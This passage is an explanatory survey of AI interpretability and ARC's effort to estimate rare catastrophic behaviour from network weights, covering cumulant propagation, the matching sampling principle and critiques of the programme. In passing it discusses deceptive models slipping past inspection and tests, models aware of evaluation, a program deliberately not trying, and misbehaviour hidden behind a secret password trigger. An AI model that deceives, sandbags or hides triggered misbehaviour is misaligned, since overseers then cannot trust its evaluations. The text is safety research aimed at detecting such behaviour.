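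Nanda takes the opposite view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argues that the tools leave too much unexplained to prove that a model has no deceptive intentions, and that better tools are unlikely to close the gap entirely. He still wants to use interpretability alongside behavioural tests and monitoring. If internal inspection and behavioural tests each miss 20 per cent of deceptive models, 4 per cent will escape both when the misses are independent, but 20 per cent will escape when both methods miss the same models.

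The evidence so far fits Nanda's position better. The descriptions of activations and the written text each revealed evaluation awareness that the other didn't, so the two work better together. Simpler tools are often better at a single task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons picked for their meaning usually detect harmful text less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. But the neurons need no labels, which is an advantage against problems nobody has seen before.

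Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people often shouldn't use opaque models at all. In Scallan's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she recalls using an opaque model to look for weak points in New York's power grid and getting repair suggestions that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and accuracy rose above the opaque model's.

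Rudin and her collaborators have proved that, under general conditions, noise in the data lets simple models perform as well as complex ones. Many different models usually fit noisy data about equally well, and some are likely to be simple. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) gives the example of predicting whether someone will be arrested again, where a few rules about age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate as a secret commercial system used in American courts.

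Her argument is strong for decisions about loans, bail or medical risk, where the data are noisy and the answer is a single number or category. It doesn't carry over easily to language models, whose abilities keep improving with size. Gao and colleagues' sparse networks show how much capability these models lose when they are made simpler. A hospital can use a short scoring sheet to predict seizures and avoid computational opacity altogether, but it can't use one to read records and draft letters.

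## Estimating behaviour from the weights without running the model

An explanation of a network doesn't have to be simple enough for a person to follow if an algorithm can use it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to build algorithms that take a network's weights and a formal description of its structure, and deduce how often the network will behave in a given way. The description could be as long as the list of weights and just as unreadable, unlike the circuits that interpretability researchers try to put into words. The algorithm's output is a single number, called a mechanistic estimate.

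ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how developers could use estimates made from the weights. They would build a detector that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic (1) or not (0). The average label over an input distribution is the rate of catastrophes. If developers could measure this rate, they could train the model to lower it. Plain sampling is too slow to measure very low rates.

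### Three rare conditions

Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Plain sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition from about a million runs and multiply the three results, which ARC estimates would take about 3 million runs in total. The answer would be rough, since a million runs contain only one case of each condition on average. With 100 million runs per condition, each estimate would have a standard error of about 10 per cent and their product would have a standard error of about 17 per cent. This would still take a tiny fraction of the computation that plain sampling needs.

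The estimate depends on the assumption that the three conditions are independent. Suppose that in one of every thousand cases where the first condition holds, whatever causes it also causes the other two. The true probability is then at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, but 3 million runs would almost certainly include no such case. Evidence for independence therefore has to come from the network's structure.

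### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. Let M be a network whose output depends on a context c and a random input x. For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every set of weights an explanation π that is at most a constant factor longer than the weights. For every tolerance ε, G must then satisfy

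running time of G ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time for one run of M

average over c of (G − mean of M)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M

where the mean and variance of M are taken over x. Sampling achieves the same with 1/ε² runs. If ε is 0.01, that means 10,000 runs. For a network that outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25, so the typical error may be at most √(0.0001 × 0.25) = 0.005. The context is there to prevent cheating. Without it, the explanation could simply contain the answer, but a short explanation has no room for the answers in every context.

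The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC hasn't formally defined. Michael Winer of ARC, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), explains that a mechanistic estimator never assumes unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose the inputs are strings of n bits, and a crude analysis of M suggests an average output of 0. The estimator then tries 100 inputs, and M outputs 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, which counts the 100 known cases and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest. If M really does always output 1, the estimator can learn this only from an explanation of why it does.

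Estimating behaviour without running the model makes sense when the model may recognise tests, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program. In the discussion of Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC considers a chess program that sometimes decides not to play well. A mechanistic estimator would give the program a lower chance of winning in those games, though it would never report that the program "isn't trying". The estimate would be lower because the explanation behind it has to include whatever makes the program win when it does try.

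The principle is compatible with computational irreducibility because it doesn't require the estimator to find a shortcut when none exists. If a network's average output depends on 1,024 effectively random calculations, the estimator can do as many of them as time allows and perform slightly better than sampling. ARC expects large gains over sampling only for networks with a lot of structure, which should include trained networks.

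For rare events, matching sampling is a low standard. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* uses the example of a lock that opens on exactly one combination. Guessing that the probability of opening it is zero takes no work and is almost exactly right. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁸, this guess has a squared error of 10⁻³⁶, while 10,000 random samples have an expected squared error of about 10⁻²². An estimator can therefore meet the standard while assigning zero probability to a possible catastrophe. To be useful, its error has to be small relative to the true probability.

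### Finding the explanation during training

Developers can use an explanation only if they can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". It says that for every training algorithm there should be an explaining algorithm that observes the training and builds up the explanation as it goes, taking at most a constant factor more time. If explaining a network took as long as training it, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

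Estimating behaviour from the finished weights alone may be hopeless. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, analysing them would give a mechanistic estimator no more information than running the network. Winer argues that ARC can avoid this problem by recording each new structure as training creates it. This would help a developer who controls the training, but not someone who downloads a finished model from a source they don't trust.

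### Cumulant propagation

ARC's most developed method is cumulant propagation. Instead of running individual inputs through a network, it works out how the numbers in each layer are distributed, starting with the inputs. It describes each distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Writing E for an average,

κ(X) = E[X]

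κ(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]

Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided a distribution is, and fourth-order cumulants measure how heavy its tails are. For a normal distribution (a bell curve), all cumulants from the third order up are zero. A few low-order cumulants therefore describe any distribution close to normal well.

Take a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1:

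y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂))

To estimate the mean of y using only means, variances and covariances:

1. Start with the inputs, whose means are 0, variances 1 and covariance 0.
2. Work out the effect of the first two ReLU neurons. Each output has a mean of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341.
3. Subtract one from the other. The means cancel and the variances add up, so the difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682.
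4. Treat the difference as normally distributed and apply the last ReLU. The mean of y comes out as √(0.682/(2π)) ≈ 0.329.

The true mean is 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282, so the estimate is 17 per cent too high. The error comes from step 4. Both inputs are negative a quarter of the time, which makes the difference exactly 0, but a normally distributed variable would almost never be exactly 0. Correcting for the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313.

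A wider network reduces the error much more. Suppose we replace each of the first two neurons with a group of 100, each with its own input, and the last neuron receives one-tenth of the difference between the two groups' sums. The mean and variance in step 3 stay the same, so the estimate is still 0.329. But the last neuron's input is now close to normally distributed because it combines many independent terms, so the estimate is only about 0.05 per cent too high.

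Covariances matter when neurons share an input. In the network y = ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)), the first two neurons are never active at the same time, and their covariance is −0.159. Including it raises the variance in step 3 from 0.682 to 1 and the estimate from 0.329 to 0.399. The higher estimate is exact because the difference between the two neurons is x. Interval bounds also lose accuracy because they ignore dependence between neurons.

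The number of cumulants grows quickly with their order. A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 pairs, 17 million triples and 4.3 billion groups of four, counting repeats. Including higher-order cumulants improves the estimate but takes more computation.

### Wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied cumulant propagation to multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every neuron is connected to every neuron in the next layer. They drew the weights at random and did no training. Each estimate was for one particular network with known weights, averaged over normally distributed inputs. For a network with n neurons in each layer, reaching a mean squared error of about ε² takes time proportional to

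n²/ε² for sampling

n/ε² for cumulant propagation

In a network of width n, one run takes about n² multiplications per layer, and sampling needs 1/ε² runs to reach an error of ε. Cumulant propagation is faster by a factor of n because the higher-order cumulants can be stored compactly. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and a target ε² of at most about 1/n². It also depends on careful treatment of cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. When Wu and colleagues left out their two adjustments for these cumulants, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

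The theorem doesn't guarantee an advantage at any particular width, so Wu and colleagues also tested ReLU networks, running each on about 17 billion random inputs to check the estimates. On networks with a width of 256 and four hidden layers (layers between input and output), cumulant propagation beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that in some cases the method matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

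They then tested rare events. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its total exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the mean output became the probability of exceeding 3. The estimate took about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 samples. If the event never occurred in that many runs, the rule of three would show only that its probability is below about one in 1,900. Cumulant propagation had a typical relative error of under 30 per cent for events with a probability of around one in 570,000, 100 times rarer than one in 5,695. It remained better than the alternatives for events almost 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

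This is the best evidence so far that researchers can predict a rare behaviour from a network's weights without seeing it happen. Training on mechanistic estimates could also make a dangerous behaviour less likely before it has ever occurred, whereas ordinary training corrects it only if it occurs in a sample. Wu and colleagues successfully used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

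These savings are in arithmetic operations. Cumulant propagation often took longer to run than sampling, because the programs spend most of their time on a small share of the operations, which nobody has yet optimised. Better programming should be able to fix that, but networks with many layers may be harder to handle.

### Wide or deep

In the same tests at width 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants. Small errors in one layer affect the next, and each ReLU adds more departures from a normal distribution. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L hidden layers and cumulants up to order K, the squared error relative to the output's variance is at most about

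constant × (L/n)ᴷ

If so, the ratio of depth to width matters more than depth alone. A public contest in 2026 gave some evidence for this. ARC acknowledged that its methods "break down as the depth grows" and offered prizes for better estimates of the average output of random networks, allowing any method. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey by a contestant, found that the benefit of third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32, and that computing fourth-order cumulants exhausted the memory of a machine with 122 gigabytes.

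The organisers made the second-phase networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. In 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, a contestant who ranked about tenth reports that cumulant propagation now beat pure sampling by a factor of about 200. The comparison with the earlier tests is only approximate, because the contest had its own scoring rules:

| Width | Hidden layers | Depth/width | Cumulant propagation compared with sampling |
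|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 1/128 | About 1,000 times better |
| 256 | 4 | 1/64 | 10 to 100 times better |
| 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Worse at the fourth order |
| 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Best contest entries mostly used sampling |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | About 200 times better |

Large language models are fairly wide for their depth. GPT-3, for example, had 96 layers and represented each token with 12,288 numbers, a depth-to-width ratio of 1/128. Depth alone might therefore not rule out the method, although the theorem doesn't cover attention, which transformers also use. The more serious difficulty is that their weights aren't random.

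### Trained networks

In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small, nearly unrelated contributions, so its total is close to normally distributed. Training can make neurons work together in specific ways, and some high-order cumulants may then matter more than the low-order ones. An algorithm that ignores those high-order cumulants could miss the behaviour that training created. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction, because every network starts out random. The missing step is a way to update the estimator each time training changes the weights. One idea is to give the estimator advice about which high-order cumulants to track.

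ARC has tried estimating the accuracy of some very small trained networks, which it describes in ARC's *AlgZoo*. They go through a list of numbers one at a time, using the same weights at each step, and then have to pick the position of the second-largest:

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy (per cent) | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99 | Far more efficient than sampling |
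| 32 | 3 | 98.5 | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3 | None that matches sampling |

The smallest network is wrong about once in 13,000 lists. The researchers divided its possible inputs into regions where the output is a linear function of the input, and found from the weights that it errs only when the two numbers are almost equal. Calculating the error rate this way took a handful of operations, while measuring it would have taken tens of thousands of samples. This approach doesn't work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps.

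The researchers worked out what several of the 16 neurons in the 432-weight network do, including one neuron that tracks the largest number seen before the latest one. This would count as a success in many interpretability studies, but the researchers couldn't turn it into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. Most of the other neurons have too many connections to explain separately, and small errors in the descriptions add up. ARC would regard a method that matched sampling on this network as a major breakthrough. Later in 2026, in the discussion of Christiano's post, ARC still described explaining these networks as a huge milestone that it had not reached.

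Weight-based estimates can beat sampling by a wide margin on random networks. But a leading language model has about a billion times as many weights as those networks, so the results are weak evidence that this will work for the models people use.

### Rare outputs of small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested a less ambitious approach on trained transformer language models with one, two or four layers. They tried to predict how often a particular unlikely token would get the highest score. The true probabilities, which they established from about 4 billion runs, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method they tested was limited to about 65,000 runs.

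Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a simple distribution to its internal numbers and calculates how often the rare output would occur under that distribution. The simplest version fits the distribution to the rare token's score minus the highest score. If this gap averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2, it has to be five standard deviations above its average for the token to have the highest score, which happens about once in 3.5 million times under a normal distribution. The estimate can be badly wrong if the real distribution has heavier tails.

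Activation extrapolation beat plain sampling, but importance sampling beat both, so it is the better choice for developers who want an estimate for a small language model. However, importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the behaviour. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a password that nobody can guess, importance sampling will find nothing, but an analysis of the weights might still detect the mechanism. Hilton's October 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, describes how the team then turned to simpler random networks and the matching sampling principle.

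### Does every surprising behaviour have a reason?

The matching sampling principle can hold only if a network's surprising behaviour has some structural cause that an explanation can describe. Mathematicians usually make a similar assumption when they find a striking pattern in their calculations. They look for a reason because they believe there is one, a belief Timothy Gowers has called the "no-coincidence principle".

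ARC's Eric Neyman proposed a precise version in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of the same length, with no two inputs giving the same output. Suppose that for one such circuit, no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so one would expect about 2ⁿ of these inputs to give such an output. If n is 10, the expected number is 1,024, and the probability of having none by chance is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

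The no-coincidence conjecture is that every circuit with this property has a reasonably short explanation for it, which a fast algorithm can check. The algorithm must accept at least one such explanation for each circuit with the property, but reject every explanation for at least 99 per cent of random circuits. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Dunbar and Aaronson have proposed also studying it in wide random neural networks.

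If the conjecture is false, a network might have an extremely improbable property, such as misbehaving on a particular set of inputs, without any explanation that an estimator could use. Even if it is true, the explanation may take far too long to find. Christiano, ARC's executive director, thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but more likely than not that finding them for neural networks is much harder than training the networks.

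### Objections to the programme

In 2025, David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, published a three-part critique, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. It covers finding explanations, detecting when a model produces a good result for the wrong reasons, and, in *Low Probability Estimation*, estimating rare failures. Winer responds that the critique predates much of what ARC now considers central, including the progress that followed the matching sampling principle. But Winer's own account leaves large gaps in all three areas.

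Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and give it to an estimator. He would regard continued failure to find explanations in simple cases as "a huge red flag". He also can't say how a method for detecting good results with bad causes would work, and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. ARC has mostly set that problem aside.

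Estimating how often rare failures occur requires an input distribution. The theorem on random networks assumes normally distributed inputs, but developers know what users ask a chatbot only from examples. Analysing a model's weights cannot show how many people want help with homework. Winer proposes using samples to learn about the inputs and reserving mechanistic analysis for the model. For example, if a developer knows that the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, they could estimate the mean from examples and then calculate the model's average output. Winer considers sampling the inputs safe because training may have shaped the model to look good to people, while nothing has shaped the natural world to deceive them. That is reasonable for homework questions, but less so for attacks, because attackers deliberately choose inputs that developers don't expect.

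Even perfect estimates would depend on the detector that defines a catastrophe. A model more capable than the detector might produce harmful outputs that the detector labels as safe, and the estimated rate of catastrophe would then be too low. Engineers who want to prove that a system is harmless have the same problem when they write the specification. Winer calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

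Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He defends the programme as a backup in case existing safety methods fail. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
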